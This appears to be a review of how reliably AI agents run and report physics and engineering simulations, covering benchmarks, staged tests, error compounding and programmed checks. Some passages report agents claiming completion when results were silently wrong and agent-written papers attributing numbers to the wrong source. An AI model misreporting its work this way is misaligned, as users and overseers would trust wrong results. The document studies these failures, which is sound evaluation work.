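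The text can also describe an old version of a figure. An agent may describe a graph, then find a bug and redraw the graph without updating the description. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), a research assistant that runs on the user's own computer, labels each file as current, stale or unverified. It also flags any reference to a file that has changed since the agent wrote the reference.

### Can someone else recompute the result?

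A direct way to test post-processing is to recompute the reported number from the raw output with an independent program and compare the two. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for simulations of wind around buildings in *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*. Their benchmark, UrbanWind-AgentBench, contains 200 tasks, and they tested agents on 30 OpenFOAM tasks with prepared reference results.

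Each task has a contract that lists what may vary, what must stay fixed and which files to deliver. One task compares three values of ground roughness with the same wind speed, wind direction, mesh and turbulence model. If the agent also changes the wind speed in one case, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of roughness.

Up to 60 points of the score are for structure, meaning the required files exist, software can read them, and they link the reported numbers to runs and raw data. Up to 40 are for the numbers themselves. In most cases, a separate program recalculates them from the raw output and compares them with the reference results.

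Qu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as a basic agent and then inside WindPilot, a system that records every command and checks the files before the agent can finish. Both versions had the same step and time limits.

| Result on 30 tasks | Basic agent | WindPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least 60 points | 28 | 29 |
| Tasks with any numerical credit | 6 | 17 |
| Tasks with full marks | 0 | 3 |
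| Average score | 62.5 | 72.5 |
| Average number of steps | 130 | 105 |

The basic agent nearly always delivered a complete-looking set of files, but on 24 tasks it got no credit for its numbers, which weren't necessarily wrong. In one task, the agent simulated all three cases but left the first case's wind-speed samples out of its list of evidence, so the scoring program couldn't recalculate the result.

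To recompute a reported number, someone needs the raw samples, the run and settings that produced them, and the formula and time window used to process them. In one task, the raw data held three velocity components at 52 points and 20 different times. The agent's first export under WindPilot left out the times. Every value could have been a sensible wind speed, but a reader couldn't have told which moment or period it described. WindPilot reported the mismatch, and the agent exported the data again and scored 90. The basic agent scored 30 on the same task.

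The times matter because a flow simulation starts from an artificial state and takes a while to settle. In another task, the agent has to determine when averaging can begin. It must compare six consecutive one-minute windows and find the point after which the wind speed drifts by no more than 5% and the turbulent energy by no more than 2%.

WindPilot found 101 distinct errors across the 30 tasks. Of these, 62 were missing or unreadable files, 15 were reported data that didn't match the raw data, and 14 were outdated fingerprints, which suggest that a file has changed since the agent recorded it. After tidying a file, WindPilot updates its fingerprint only if the old one was still correct, because replacing an outdated fingerprint would hide the evidence that the file had changed.

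The checks seem to have helped more than the instructions. On 28 tasks, a version with the contract in its prompt and a separate computing environment averaged 62.3 points, compared with 62.6 for the basic agent. The average rose to 70.5 only after Qu and colleagues added file checks, a review by a language model and limits on long-running commands. They added all three at once, so the benefit of each is unknown.

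Each version attempted each task only once, and the 95% confidence interval for WindPilot's 10-point gain runs from 3.6 to 16.7. Most of the gain came from tasks about the incoming wind and other boundary conditions. On the 16 tasks centred on solving the flow, the average rose only from 67.4 to 68.6. The count of 17 tasks with numerical credit is a generous measure of success, because on some tasks part of that credit is for the format of the results and for meeting set thresholds.

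A reported number can be recomputed from the solver's raw output and still be physically wrong. If the simulation used the wrong wind speed, repeating the calculation gives the same wrong answer. In one WindPilot task, the agent corrected the heating of the ground, reran all three cases and linked its results to the new runs. It earned 25 of the 40 numerical points, for raw evidence and recomputation, but missed the other 15. In a similar task, those 15 points are for agreement with the reference, so the agent probably reported numbers that could be recomputed but didn't match the reference.

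Qu and colleagues produced their references with OpenFOAM too, so even a match would show only that two simulations agree. Checking whether the wind really behaves that way requires measurements.

People outside a project often can't attempt the recomputation. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 research systems, mostly in machine learning. Code had been published for 83% of them, but the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a run had been published for only 38%.

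### From the result file to the text

An agent can calculate a number correctly and still attach it to the wrong claim. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents 15 open research problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. The agents ran their own computations and wrote 135 papers. Their instructions required every number to trace to a log entry, but 114 of the papers failed an integrity check by a language model.

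Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand to find where the unsupported ones came from. Of these, 211 were reported results, and the rest were settings or extraction errors. They traced 158 of the results to the right source. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files only as the value of something else, and 6 didn't appear there at all. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they found that about 81% of the unsupported numbers came from the wrong source.

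The table gives some examples.

| What the paper reported | Where the value appeared in the files |
|---|---|
| The error of the proposed method | The standard deviation of a different experiment |
| The accuracy of the proposed method's quantum state | The same measure for the baseline method |
| An average over three runs | The value from a single run |
| How many times more gates a quantum circuit needed | A line giving a computing time of 1.57 seconds |

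Most of these values look normal because they are real results for closely related quantities. Searching the files for the number therefore usually doesn't reveal the mistake. In the labelled samples, 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers passed this check.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that misattribution is a much bigger problem in these papers than invention. The counts alone don't prove this, because the files contain so many numbers that an invented one would often match by chance and look misattributed. When the researchers created false values by changing the last digits of reported ones, 88% of the false values also matched something in the files. The computing time in the table may be such a chance match. A standard deviation reported in place of an error, or a baseline result in place of the new method's, is better evidence of a mix-up.

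They also built a program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same number in the files. People agreed with 78 of its 85 certifications. But it certified only about a third of the properly sourced numbers, so an uncertified number needs a closer look but isn't necessarily wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labellers, recognised far more of the properly sourced numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong source.

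Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend inserting numbers into the text directly from the result files. They expect this to remove most of the misattribution, but they didn't test it. Direct insertion would prevent copying errors and could keep the text up to date after a rerun, but the agent would still have to choose the right entry. If it chose the baseline's result, the software would insert the wrong number every time.

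## How often is a completed run correct, and how do errors add up over the steps?

In published tests, the share of completed simulations that are correct ranges from under 10% to over 95%. The tests differ in the model behind the agent, the difficulty of the problems and the definition of "correct", so a success rate means little unless the reader knows all three.

### The gap in 2025

Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *CFDLLMBench*, published a set of OpenFOAM problems called FoamBench, which later studies have reused. It has 110 basic cases, all variations on 11 OpenFOAM tutorials, and 16 advanced cases written by experts. A case counts as a success if it runs and its final flow fields match those of a reference simulation. If yᵢ is the reference value at point i and ŷᵢ is the agent's value, the error is

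E = Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σyᵢ²

and it may be at most 10%.

The best combination was Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Foam-Agent. Of the basic cases, 92 (83.6%) ran, but only 37 (33.6%) succeeded. Of the 16 advanced cases, 10 ran and 4 succeeded.

The reviewer, which corrects failed runs, widened the gap between completed and correct runs. Without it, 41 basic cases ran to completion and 22 gave correct results. With it, 92 ran to completion and 37 gave correct results, so the number of completed runs with wrong results rose from 19 to 55.

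The 10% limit is looser than it sounds because the errors are squared. If every value in the simulation were 30% too high, E would be 0.3², or 9%, and the case would pass. But the limit can also be too strict. Vortices behind a cylinder travel downstream in a regular pattern, and a simulation that produces them slightly early or late has the wrong value at almost every point. For a pure wave that is out of step by an angle φ, E = 2(1 − cos φ), which exceeds 10% once the wave is about a twentieth of a cycle off. A timing error of that size wouldn't matter to an engineer who only wants the average drag.

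### When every case runs

*Towards LLM-enabled autonomous combustion research* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes FlamePilot, an agent for combustion research. FlamePilot ran all 16 advanced cases and succeeded on 7, compared with 4 for Foam-Agent. The paper doesn't name FlamePilot's model, so the improvement may come from a better model, a better system or both.

Xiao and colleagues object that a point-by-point comparison penalises plausible solutions for small differences in the mesh or the boundaries. They also found some of FlamePilot's meshes better than the reference ones. The published scores imply that eight of the nine unsuccessful cases had errors above 30%, but this doesn't refute the objection, because vortices a tenth of a cycle out of step would produce errors that large. Inspecting the flow fields can't show whether the solutions are correct, since silent errors also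 look plausible. Comparing the average drag, or how often vortices form, would be a better test.

*A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, tests named models on these cases. They judged nine of the sixteen to be close variants of tutorials. When MiniMax-M2.1 was told to start from a tutorial, all nine ran and seven had errors below 10%. The model did much worse when it had to make a new mesh. In four cases with an obstacle in the flow, it left the obstacle out twice and once reused a tutorial's mesh with the cylinder in the wrong place. GPT-5.2 made usable meshes and completed all four, but the paper doesn't report their error against the reference.

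### What newer models changed

Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, gave the 110 basic cases to general coding agents and also compared the flow fields with the reference. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code succeeded on 106 cases (96.4%), and GPT-5.5 in Codex succeeded on 102.

Shi and Zhang compare these results with 88.2% for the specialised system Foam-Agent 2.0. That figure appears to be the share of cases that ran in Foam-Agent 2.0's own test, whether or not the results were correct. Measured by correct fields, the advance since 2025 is much larger, from 34% to 96%.

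The agents had help from the relevant tutorial, which they had to read before starting each case. Without tutorials, Claude Opus 4.6 got 89 cases right (80.9%). Adapting a tutorial is also fairly easy simulation work. Shi and Zhang gave the same agents 15 problems for the commercial solver COMSOL, each of which required one number within 10% of the reference. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each solved only 5.

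Every figure comes from a single run per case. These are mid-2026 results, and stronger models have come out since.

### Scoring the requested quantity

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EasyFoam*, separated three questions that a single success rate mixes together:

- Did the preparation, the solver and the other required programs all finish?
- Is the solution numerically sound, for example stable and converged on an adequate mesh?
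- Does the quantity the user wanted, such as a drag coefficient, agree with the reference and with physical limits?

A check fails if the agent hasn't left enough evidence to decide it. Yin and colleagues applied these checks to all 126 FoamBench cases and to ExtFoamBench, a new set of 100 harder tasks. The new tasks include simulating a supersonic nozzle, a stirred reactor and the airflow around a car, and some need several linked runs. Every system used DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

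| Test | System | Completed | Numerically sound | Requested quantity right | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoamBench (126) | EasyFoam | 123 | 94 | 55 | 52 |
| | ChatCFD | 44 | 41 | 21 | 21 |
| | Foam-Agent | 75 | 46 | 5 | 5 |
| | MetaOpenFOAM 2.0 | 36 | 29 | 7 | 6 |
| ExtFoamBench (100) | EasyFoam | 72 | 62 | 7 | 6 |
| | ChatCFD | 13 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| | Foam-Agent | 27 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
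| | MetaOpenFOAM 2.0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Foam-Agent completed many more runs than ChatCFD on FoamBench, but ChatCFD produced four times as many acceptable results. The three older systems were built for versions of OpenFOAM other than the one used in this test, which may have caused some of their runs to fail.

On ExtFoamBench, 56 of EasyFoam's solutions were numerically sound but failed on the requested quantity. In 51 of these, the agent had extracted the required quantities, but at least one was wrong, such as the shape of a bubble or a flow rate. Strict tolerances don't explain why the three older systems scored zero, because doubling the tolerances left their scores at zero.

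"Completed" needs a definition, because a solver can exit normally before running all the iterations the user requested. In one FoamBench case, the user asked for 500 iterations, but the solver stopped after 145 and exited normally. The agent had copied a tutorial that contained a rule to stop early once the solution settled. With repair switched off, the agent noticed the conflict and left it in place. The full system removed the rule and reran the case, which then passed every check. An agent's claim that it has finished is also weak evidence. Rodrigues and Rodrigues (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, found that four models making computer-aided designs claimed completion on 98% of attempts, although 14.1% of attempts were silently wrong.

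EasyFoam reached 41% on FoamBench and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 96%, but we can't tell from these figures which agent is better. The two tests used different models, different versions of OpenFOAM and different criteria, and only EasyFoam's included the 16 advanced cases.

### Reproducing published findings

Benchmark prompts usually state most of the set-up, but a researcher who wants to reproduce a paper has to work it out. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces AutoMat, a test built from 85 claims in ten papers. Some claims rest on simulations and others on machine learning. The agent receives the paper, one claim and sometimes code or data, and has to produce evidence for or against the claim.

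A language model with access to the experts' procedure scored each attempt from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a success. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 53% of the claims, and Codex with GPT-5.4 on 23%. On 40 attempts that experts also scored, the grading model's score was within one point of theirs 80% of the time. This agreement is close enough to compare agents roughly, but a one-point difference can change whether an attempt counts as a success.

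When the task came with the custom code, trained models or data it depended on, success rates ranged from 37% to 71% across the five agents. When the agents had to reconstruct the procedure mainly from the paper, all but Claude Opus 4.6 had success rates near zero. The most common fault was an incomplete procedure, which the scoring model found in 47% of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts and 66% of GPT-5.4's.

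A matching number did not always mean that the run had succeeded. One agent reproduced a published number almost exactly but calculated it from a different subset of the data, so it hadn't tested the paper's conclusion.

### How errors multiply

An agent that is good at every step can still fail often, because the final answer is right only if every step is. For a pipeline with five steps, the overall success rate is

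P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

where p₁ is the pass rate of the first step, p₂ is the pass rate of the second step among runs that passed the first, and so on. If every rate is 95%, P is 0.95⁵, or 77%. With twenty such steps it is 36%. To get 95% overall from five steps, each has to succeed 99% of the time.

Each step's failure rate has to come from runs that passed the earlier steps. Suppose someone tests five steps separately and each fails in 5% of cases. The share of cases that get through the whole pipeline could be anywhere from 75%, if the failures never overlap, to 95%, if the same difficult cases fail at every step.

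Repair reduces the number of errors and changes the kind that remain. Suppose a run has five steps and each step goes wrong 5% of the time. If four out of five of these errors are obvious and the agent repairs them, the errors that go unnoticed affect 1% of steps. About 95% of runs then end correctly, and the other 5% all end with a plausible wrong answer.

The weakest step also limits how much improving the other steps can help. On ExtFoamBench, EasyFoam completed 72% of the tasks. If all its numerically sound solutions came from completed runs, 86% of those runs were sound, and 10% of the sound ones passed the last check. Multiplying the three rates gives an overall success rate of 6%. Completing every task, with the other two rates unchanged, would raise it only to about 8%.

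### A test in five stages

Park and colleagues measured this effect in Paimon's lithium-diffusion calculation, with GPT-5 planning the work and GPT-5-mini doing most of it. They divided the calculation into five stages: preparing the molecules, two rounds of equilibration, starting the final run, and calculating the diffusion coefficient. Because a full simulation takes about twelve hours, they didn't run it each time. When the agent passed the check for a stage, it received a precomputed result and moved on to the next stage. If the agent failed, the attempt ended.

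In 300 attempts each, the basic system succeeded 29.7% of the time and the full version 74.7%. The full version added the file contract (notes that explain how to read each result file), a critic, and a memory of earlier successful runs with a different solvent. If all five stages had the same pass rate, that rate would be 78% for the basic system and 94% for the full version.

The gains were uneven. The file contract raised the pass rate for starting the final run by about 30 percentage points, mainly because the agent stopped choosing the wrong snapshot. The critic helped most with the diffusion coefficient. The memory helped a little at every stage.

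Allowing the models more reasoning raised the success rate to 90.0%. This figure comes from 100 attempts with a single solvent, so it is less reliable than the others.

The staged test is easier than real work in that each new stage starts from a correct result, but harder in that an agent that makes a mistake has no chance to notice it later.

### Thirty full simulations

Park and colleagues therefore also ran the complete simulation 30 times, with the file contract and the critic but without the memory. Twenty-two runs had no errors, 4 had benign errors and 4 had silent errors. None had a loud error, so the user would have had no sign from the outcome that four answers were wrong. With only 30 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the silent-error rate is wide, from about 5% to 30%.

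They then gave the whole job to a single GPT-5 agent, also 30 times. It passed 17 times and made 1 loud error and 12 silent ones. A user who discarded the obviously impossible answer would have had 29 plausible results, of which 41% were wrong.

A better-designed single agent might make fewer errors, so Park and colleagues don't conclude that several agents are better than one. Other evidence also gives little reason to prefer a more elaborate system. Shi and Zhang's best results came from single coding agents. In AutoMat, Huang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 both in ordinary Claude Code and in a system that forced the work into four fixed phases. The fixed phases gave no clear overall advantage.

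### People get different answers too

Human researchers don't always agree either, even on simple simulations. In *Round Robin Study* (Schappals, Mecklenfeld and colleagues, 2017), five research groups worked on the same 24 molecular simulation tasks. They used eight codes to calculate the density and energy of four liquid hydrocarbons from prescribed force models.

Some of the first results differed very widely, and most of these differences came from input errors or miscommunication. A coordinator told the groups which results looked like outliers, without sharing the other groups' numbers, and the groups corrected their work over about six months.

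Even then, the results often differed by more than their statistical errors. For one model with rigid bonds, the groups' densities lay within ±0.2% to ±0.6% of the average, depending on the liquid. This is close enough for many purposes, but well above the statistical errors of the most precise codes, which were about ±0.05%. When the bonds could stretch, the spread reached ±4.9% for the density of ethane and ±9.7% for the energy of butane. Two groups using the same code didn't always agree within their error bars.

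These figures mean that an agent's result can differ from a published one without the agent having made a mistake. They also suggest that a test's tolerance should allow for the spread between competent researchers. They can't be compared with an agent's error rate as a human equivalent, because the groups had months of feedback and nobody knew the exact answers.

Runs of an agent vary partly for a similar reason, since agents, like people, have to make choices that the instructions leave open. Paimon, for example, handled poor fits inconsistently, and Park and colleagues expect a more precise instruction to reduce this variation.

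### What repeated runs can and cannot show

One success is weak evidence that an agent that works differently each time is reliable. An agent that solves a problem 80% of the time will solve it three times in a row only 51% of the time. Lei and colleagues therefore ran each MarkovSim problem three times.

Repeating a task can also expose a wrong answer. Sato and colleagues found the errors in their PHITS tasks because ten runs of the same task gave different results.

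Agreement between runs is less informative, because every run can make the same mistake. The basic version of Paimon's LAMMPS agent misused the "com" option in 99 of 100 scripts. At that rate, ten runs would all be wrong about 90% of the time. Their results would then differ only by statistical noise, and a majority vote would give the wrong answer. Repeating the full simulation ten times would also take about 120 hours of computing.

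Schappals and colleagues make the same distinction for human work. Repeating a simulation measures its statistical error, but finding a systematic error requires someone to do the work differently. For an agent, that could mean using another model, another solver or an independently written input file. Comparing the results still can't reveal a mistake the runs share, such as a wrong temperature in the original request.

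## Which errors can programmed checks catch?

A programmed check applies a fixed rule, such as "the density must be positive", and always gives the same result on the same files. It can therefore catch a mistake that an agent repeats in every run, if someone has written a rule for it.

Taverniers and colleagues built a series of such checks around GEOS. The table lists the checks in the order they run, followed by comparison with a known solution, which the researchers did separately.

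| Check | Question | Error it can catch | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | Does the solver accept the names and structure in the file? | An attribute name from an old release | A valid name with the wrong value |
| Admissibility | Are the values, and their combinations, possible? | Rock with a negative density | A permeability that belongs to a different layer |
| Input fidelity | Does the file match the request? | Injection at 10 kg/s instead of 2 kg/s | A mesh too coarse for an accurate answer |
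| Physics | Does the result obey physical laws? | Carbon dioxide that appears from nowhere | Injection at the wrong rate |
| Output fidelity | Do the results match the request, and any agreed reference? | Storage that keeps growing after injection should have stopped | An input error that has not yet affected the results |
| Known solution | Does the solver reproduce an answer known from elsewhere? | A wrong term in the equations | A wrong value in a case with no known answer |

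The first three checks need only the input file, so they take almost no compute. Some admissibility rules limit a single number. For example, Poisson's ratio, which measures how much a material narrows when stretched, can't exceed 0.5 in ordinary materials. Others compare values. The grains in a porous rock have to be stiffer than the rock as a whole, so a file can fail even if each stiffness would be reasonable by itself. A dry run can also apply rules of this kind. In an example from Dawson and colleagues, a dry run rejected a spin setting that requires two electrons for a hydrogen atom, which has only one.

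### Eighty attempts at two storage problems

In their main experiment, Taverniers and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 two problems about storing carbon dioxide underground. In one, a plume of gas rises through a water-filled rock layer for a year. In the other, one well injects carbon dioxide and another withdraws fluid. With the repair loop switched off, the model attempted each problem ten times using each of four versions of the system, making 80 attempts. An attempt was accepted only if the simulation finished and passed every required check.

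Each row of the table adds something to the version above it.

| Version | Files that satisfied the schema | Accepted simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| + documentation, examples and instructions | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| + automatic corrections to the file's structure | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| + calculated starting state and well pressures | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Documentation was enough to get the names and structure right. The remaining errors were mostly in numbers that depend on one another. The starting pressure at depth d, for instance, has to support the weight of all the brine above:

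p(d) = p(0) + ∫ ρg dd′

where p(0) is the pressure at the top, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and the integral runs from the top down to d. The brine's density ρ itself depends on pressure and temperature, so the model can't just copy a figure from an example. In the third version, all ten plume files failed to reproduce the requested starting pressure and temperature.

The well pressures depend on this calculation too. The request required the injection well to stay below 1.2 times the rock's initial pressure, and the other well to stay below the rock's pressure. If the rock is at 20 megapascals, the limits are 24 and 20 megapascals. These relationships were wrong in nine of the ten two-well files, and the tenth stopped at a pressure limit before the run. In the fourth version, ordinary code calculated the starting pressure from the fluid model that GEOS would use, then set the well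 pressures relative to it.

The automatic corrections turned out to be necessary, although the table shows no benefit from them. Taverniers and colleagues reran 20 saved files with the calculations switched on, once with the corrections and once without. All 20 passed with the corrections, but only 9 passed without them. Most of the failures were two-well files that lacked a pressure calculation the new well settings relied on.

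The checks rejected bad runs, but the improvement came from code that calculated the right values in the first place. The result of 20 out of 20 is also less general than it looks, because Taverniers and colleagues wrote both the calculations and the checks, and had used both problems while developing the code. The experiment shows that such code can make a model reliable on problems its developers have prepared for, but not how the system would do on a new one.

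### Twelve times too much carbon dioxide

Taverniers and colleagues found one of the errors in the table by accident during development. A request specified injection at 2 kg/s for 1,460 days, then monitoring without injection until day 3,650. The requested mass was

2 × 1,460 × 86,400 = 252,288,000 kg

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The model's files used 10 or 5 kg/s instead and never stopped injecting. Over the full 3,650 days, that gives

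10 × 3,650 × 86,400 = 3,153,600,000 kg

or half as much at 5 kg/s. The simulations therefore injected 12.5 or 6.25 times the requested amount. They still passed the mass-balance check, since the stored and injected amounts agreed.

Two fidelity checks now cover this error. The first compares the rate, units and dates in the file with the request before the run. The second checks afterwards that the stored mass is within 1% of 252,288,000 kg on day 1,460 and stays nearly constant from then on. At 10 kg/s, the stored mass on that day would be five times too large. Taverniers and colleagues also had ordinary code write the injection schedule, and five new runs of the same problem passed.

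These checks compare a few named values, but a program by Song and colleagues checks the equations themselves. Each object in a MOOSE input file adds a known term to the equations, so the program can reconstruct the problem from the file without running the solver. It then compares each term, coefficient and boundary condition with those in an expert's version. If it can't determine whether two items match, it reports them as unresolved and doesn't accept the file.

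To test the program, Song and colleagues altered the experts' files. They made 962 harmless changes, such as renaming a variable or splitting one term into two, and the program accepted them all. They also made 1,313 harmful changes, such as deleting a term or reversing the sign of a reaction. The program flagged 1,286 of these and did not accept the other 27. A plain comparison of objects and values would have wrongly flagged 742 of the harmless changes.

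The program doesn't assess the mesh or the solver's accuracy. In a test on files written by language models, 6 of the 48 completed simulations that satisfied every check still differed from the reference solution by more than 1%.

A checking program also needs a correct statement of what the user wanted. In normal use no expert version exists, so a language model has to extract that statement from the request. When GPT-5.4 mini did this and then used the program's report to repair its files, 35 files ended up further from the expert version. In 28 of them, the model's statement was wrong, the program correctly reported that the file didn't match it, and the model introduced new errors to make the file match.

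### Errors that pass the physics checks

Taverniers and colleagues also tested what would happen without the input checks. They planted seven errors, one at a time, in a working file for a simulation of fluid flow and rock deformation:

| Planted error | What happened |
|---|---|
| Negative stiffness | GEOS stopped at the start |
| Poisson's ratio of 0.95 | GEOS stopped at the start |
| Reference to a region that doesn't exist | GEOS stopped at the start |
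| Grains softer than the rock they form | GEOS stopped at the start |
| Rock that is 180% empty space | Run finished, physics checks failed |
| Solid rock with negative density | Run finished, physics checks passed |
| Sealing layer as permeable as the storage layer | Run finished, physics checks passed |

The negative rock density passed because the density check after the run reads the fluid's density, not the rock's. The full system would have caught this error before the run.

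The leaky seal is more worrying. Its permeability is a possible value, and the results matched those from the undamaged file over the simulated period, so no check on those results could have found the error. But it could matter a great deal in a longer simulation of whether the gas stays underground. Finding it requires comparing each layer's permeability with the request. One of the system's checks does compare permeabilities, but it passes if any value in the file is within a factor of 12 of the requested one, so it can catch a units error but not a value in the wrong layer.

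In another test, the physics checks detected all 15 bad values and raised no false alarms on good ones. But Taverniers and colleagues passed the values directly to the checking functions, so the test didn't cover reading the right quantity from the simulation's files. A check that reads the fluid's density instead of the rock's won't catch an error in the rock's density, even if the checking function works perfectly.

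A simulation can also be inaccurate while obeying the physical laws. When Taverniers and colleagues lengthened the first time step, the run passed every physics check but differed from the original by up to 8.57%. The output-fidelity check rejected the run because the limit was 1%. Taverniers and colleagues hadn't established how accurate the original was, so the comparison shows only that the two runs disagree.

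### Mesh convergence

One way to estimate accuracy without a reference is to repeat the simulation on finer meshes. A solver divides space into cells, and smaller cells normally bring the result closer to the exact solution of the equations. NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial hosted by NASA, describes the standard method. It assumes that the result f depends on the cell size h as

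f(h) = f₀ + Chᵖ

where f₀ is the result for infinitely small cells, C is a constant, and p is the order of convergence, which determines how fast the error shrinks.

Suppose an agent gets 0.90, 0.97 and 0.99 on three meshes, each with cells half as wide as the last. The result changes by 0.07 and then by 0.02. Halving the cells should divide the error by 2ᵖ, and the changes shrink by the same factor, so

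2ᵖ = 0.07/0.02 = 3.5

p = log 3.5/log 2 ≈ 1.8

The remaining error on the finest mesh is then about 0.02/(3.5 − 1) = 0.008, which gives

f₀ ≈ 0.99 + 0.008 = 0.998

If the solver's method has a theoretical order of 2, an observed order of 1.8 is reassuring. A very different value suggests that the meshes are still too coarse or that something is wrong. Phillips and Roy (2014) note that the extrapolation is accurate only when the meshes are fine enough for the error to follow this pattern.

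They also say that the method estimates the exact solution to the equations being solved. The results can converge just as neatly if those equations are wrong. Suppose the three numbers are the heat flow through a machine part whose surfaces have fixed temperatures, and the agent enters half the correct conductivity. Every result is then halved, to 0.45, 0.485 and 0.495. The changes are 0.035 and 0.01, so their ratio is still 3.5 and the order is still 1.8. The extrapolated value is 0.499, half the correct answer, and the convergence study shows no sign of the error.

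Similarly, a finer mesh wouldn't have restored the methane that the wrong transport equation removed from the simulated graphene reactor. *False Summit and Silent Drift* puts the mesh study in the last step of its recommended workflow, after separate checks on the physics. This order makes sense because measuring numerical error is of little use when the physics is wrong.

Someone also has to decide how much change between meshes is acceptable. *CFD Forge* (Oza, Johnson and Barati Farimani, 2026) describes an OpenFOAM agent in which a language model proposes each next step, and programmed checks decide whether to accept a result. In one case, the agent was asked whether a simulation of supersonic flow over a step depended on the mesh. The agent increased the number of cells from 4,032 to 16,128, both runs passed their checks, and the model proposed accepting the result. The program rejected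 the proposal and recorded the outcome as inconclusive because nobody had set a limit on how much the results could differ between the two meshes.

### Has the simulation run for long enough?

A simulation can also stop too early. In one run by Oza and colleagues, a simulation of flow through a nozzle failed three of its 20 checks after 1 millisecond. The mass entering and leaving differed by 1.35%, and the flow was still drifting by 2%. The agent continued the run to 6 milliseconds, and all 20 checks passed.

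A check has to measure the right quantity. Oza and colleagues also simulated turbulent flow past a cube. The solver finished normally and the average drag had settled, so an engineer who looked only at the drag would have accepted the run. But the sideways forces on the cube were swinging more and more widely. Their growth ratio was 2.10, above the limit of 1.25, so the check rejected the run.

Programmed checks are well suited to catching simulation runs that stopped too early. In *AI CFD Scientist* (2026), a model that inspected the output tended to accept such runs when they looked consistent. The paper proposes having a program test whether the results have levelled off before the model reviews them.

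### Problems with known answers

Some problems have answers that are known without running the simulation. *FEM-Bench* (2025) lists several standard tests from mechanics. In a patch test, for example, the solver stretches a small group of irregular cells evenly, and every cell should show the same strain. In a symmetry test, a symmetrical part under a symmetrical load should deform symmetrically.

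Most realistic equations have no solution that anyone can write down. A common way round this is to choose the answer first and work out which problem it solves, called the method of manufactured solutions. Take the equation

−u″ = s

for a temperature u along a rod with a heat source s. If we choose u = sin(πx), the source has to be s = π² sin(πx). We give the solver this source and compare its answer with sin(πx).

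*Development of Anisotropic Magnetized Viscosity for Magnetized Liner Inertial Fusion Simulations* (2026) uses the method to test new code for a fusion simulation. The code is second-order in space and first-order in time, so halving the cell size should cut the error from the mesh to a quarter, and halving the time step should halve the error from the time step. If the errors shrink more slowly, the code may contain a mistake.

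This check tests the solver but gives little evidence of whether an agent entered the right values for a particular user. It matters most when an agent writes its own equations or adds a new term to an established code.

Taverniers and colleagues tested GEOS, without an agent, on a problem that has a textbook solution. A load presses on a 10-metre column of wet, porous material and gradually squeezes the water out. The table shows the largest errors they found at four sampled times.

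| Cells | Longest time step | Pressure error | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.25 s | 1.05% | 3.3% |
| 80 | 0.25 s | 0.99% | 3.1% |
| 80 | 0.0625 s | 0.33% | 1.1% |

Doubling the number of cells barely reduced the error, but cutting the time step to a quarter removed about two thirds of it. Someone who refined only the mesh might have thought the answer was accurate when the displacement was still 3% off. A convergence study therefore has to vary the time step as well as the mesh.

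A published simulation is a weaker reference than an exact solution. Taverniers and colleagues reran an expert's input file for a standard carbon dioxide storage problem and compared it with official results from the same solver. The amount of mobile gas in one region agreed to within 1.6% over 1,000 years, but the rerun ended with 3.2 times as much carbon dioxide in the sealing rock. Some of the gap may come from differences in how the two sets of results were calculated from the simulations.

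### How AutoMOOSE tries to disprove its results

*AutoMOOSE* (first posted in March 2026) tests each finished simulation against predictions that should hold if the physics is right. Its main application is the growth of crystal grains in hot copper, where large grains absorb small ones. If there are N₀ grains at the start and N(t) at time t, theory predicts that in two dimensions

1/N(t) − 1/N₀ = kt

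where k is the growth rate. The tests require the initial number of grains to match the request and the number never to rise. A graph of 1/N against time must also be close to a straight line, with an R² of at least 0.90. When there are runs at several temperatures, k has to increase with temperature in the way theory predicts.

The tests are stricter for a second problem, the separation of an iron–chromium alloy into two phases, because they are based on exact laws. The total amount of chromium may drift by at most 10 parts per million, and in the reported run it drifted by 6.3. The free energy must also fall overall, and the two phases must approach their known compositions.

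AutoMOOSE wrote a valid input file for each of 25 grain-growth tasks. Nineteen of the simulations finished, and 15 of those passed every test. The other four missed the required R². Two faults in the code that writes the input files caused the six unfinished runs. *AutoMOOSE* reports that exactly these 15 passing runs also met a separate set of scoring criteria. This is weak support for the tests, because the tests and the criteria include the same R² rule.

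The R² rule can reject a sound simulation. In a demonstration with 15 grains at 450 K, AutoMOOSE's simulation had an R² of 0.749, and a matching simulation written by a person had 0.750. Both would fail the test, although their growth rates agreed to within 0.5%. Only two grains disappeared during each run, so N fell in a couple of abrupt steps that a straight line couldn't fit well. In such cases, passing partly depends on whether the simulation has enough grains and runs for long enough.

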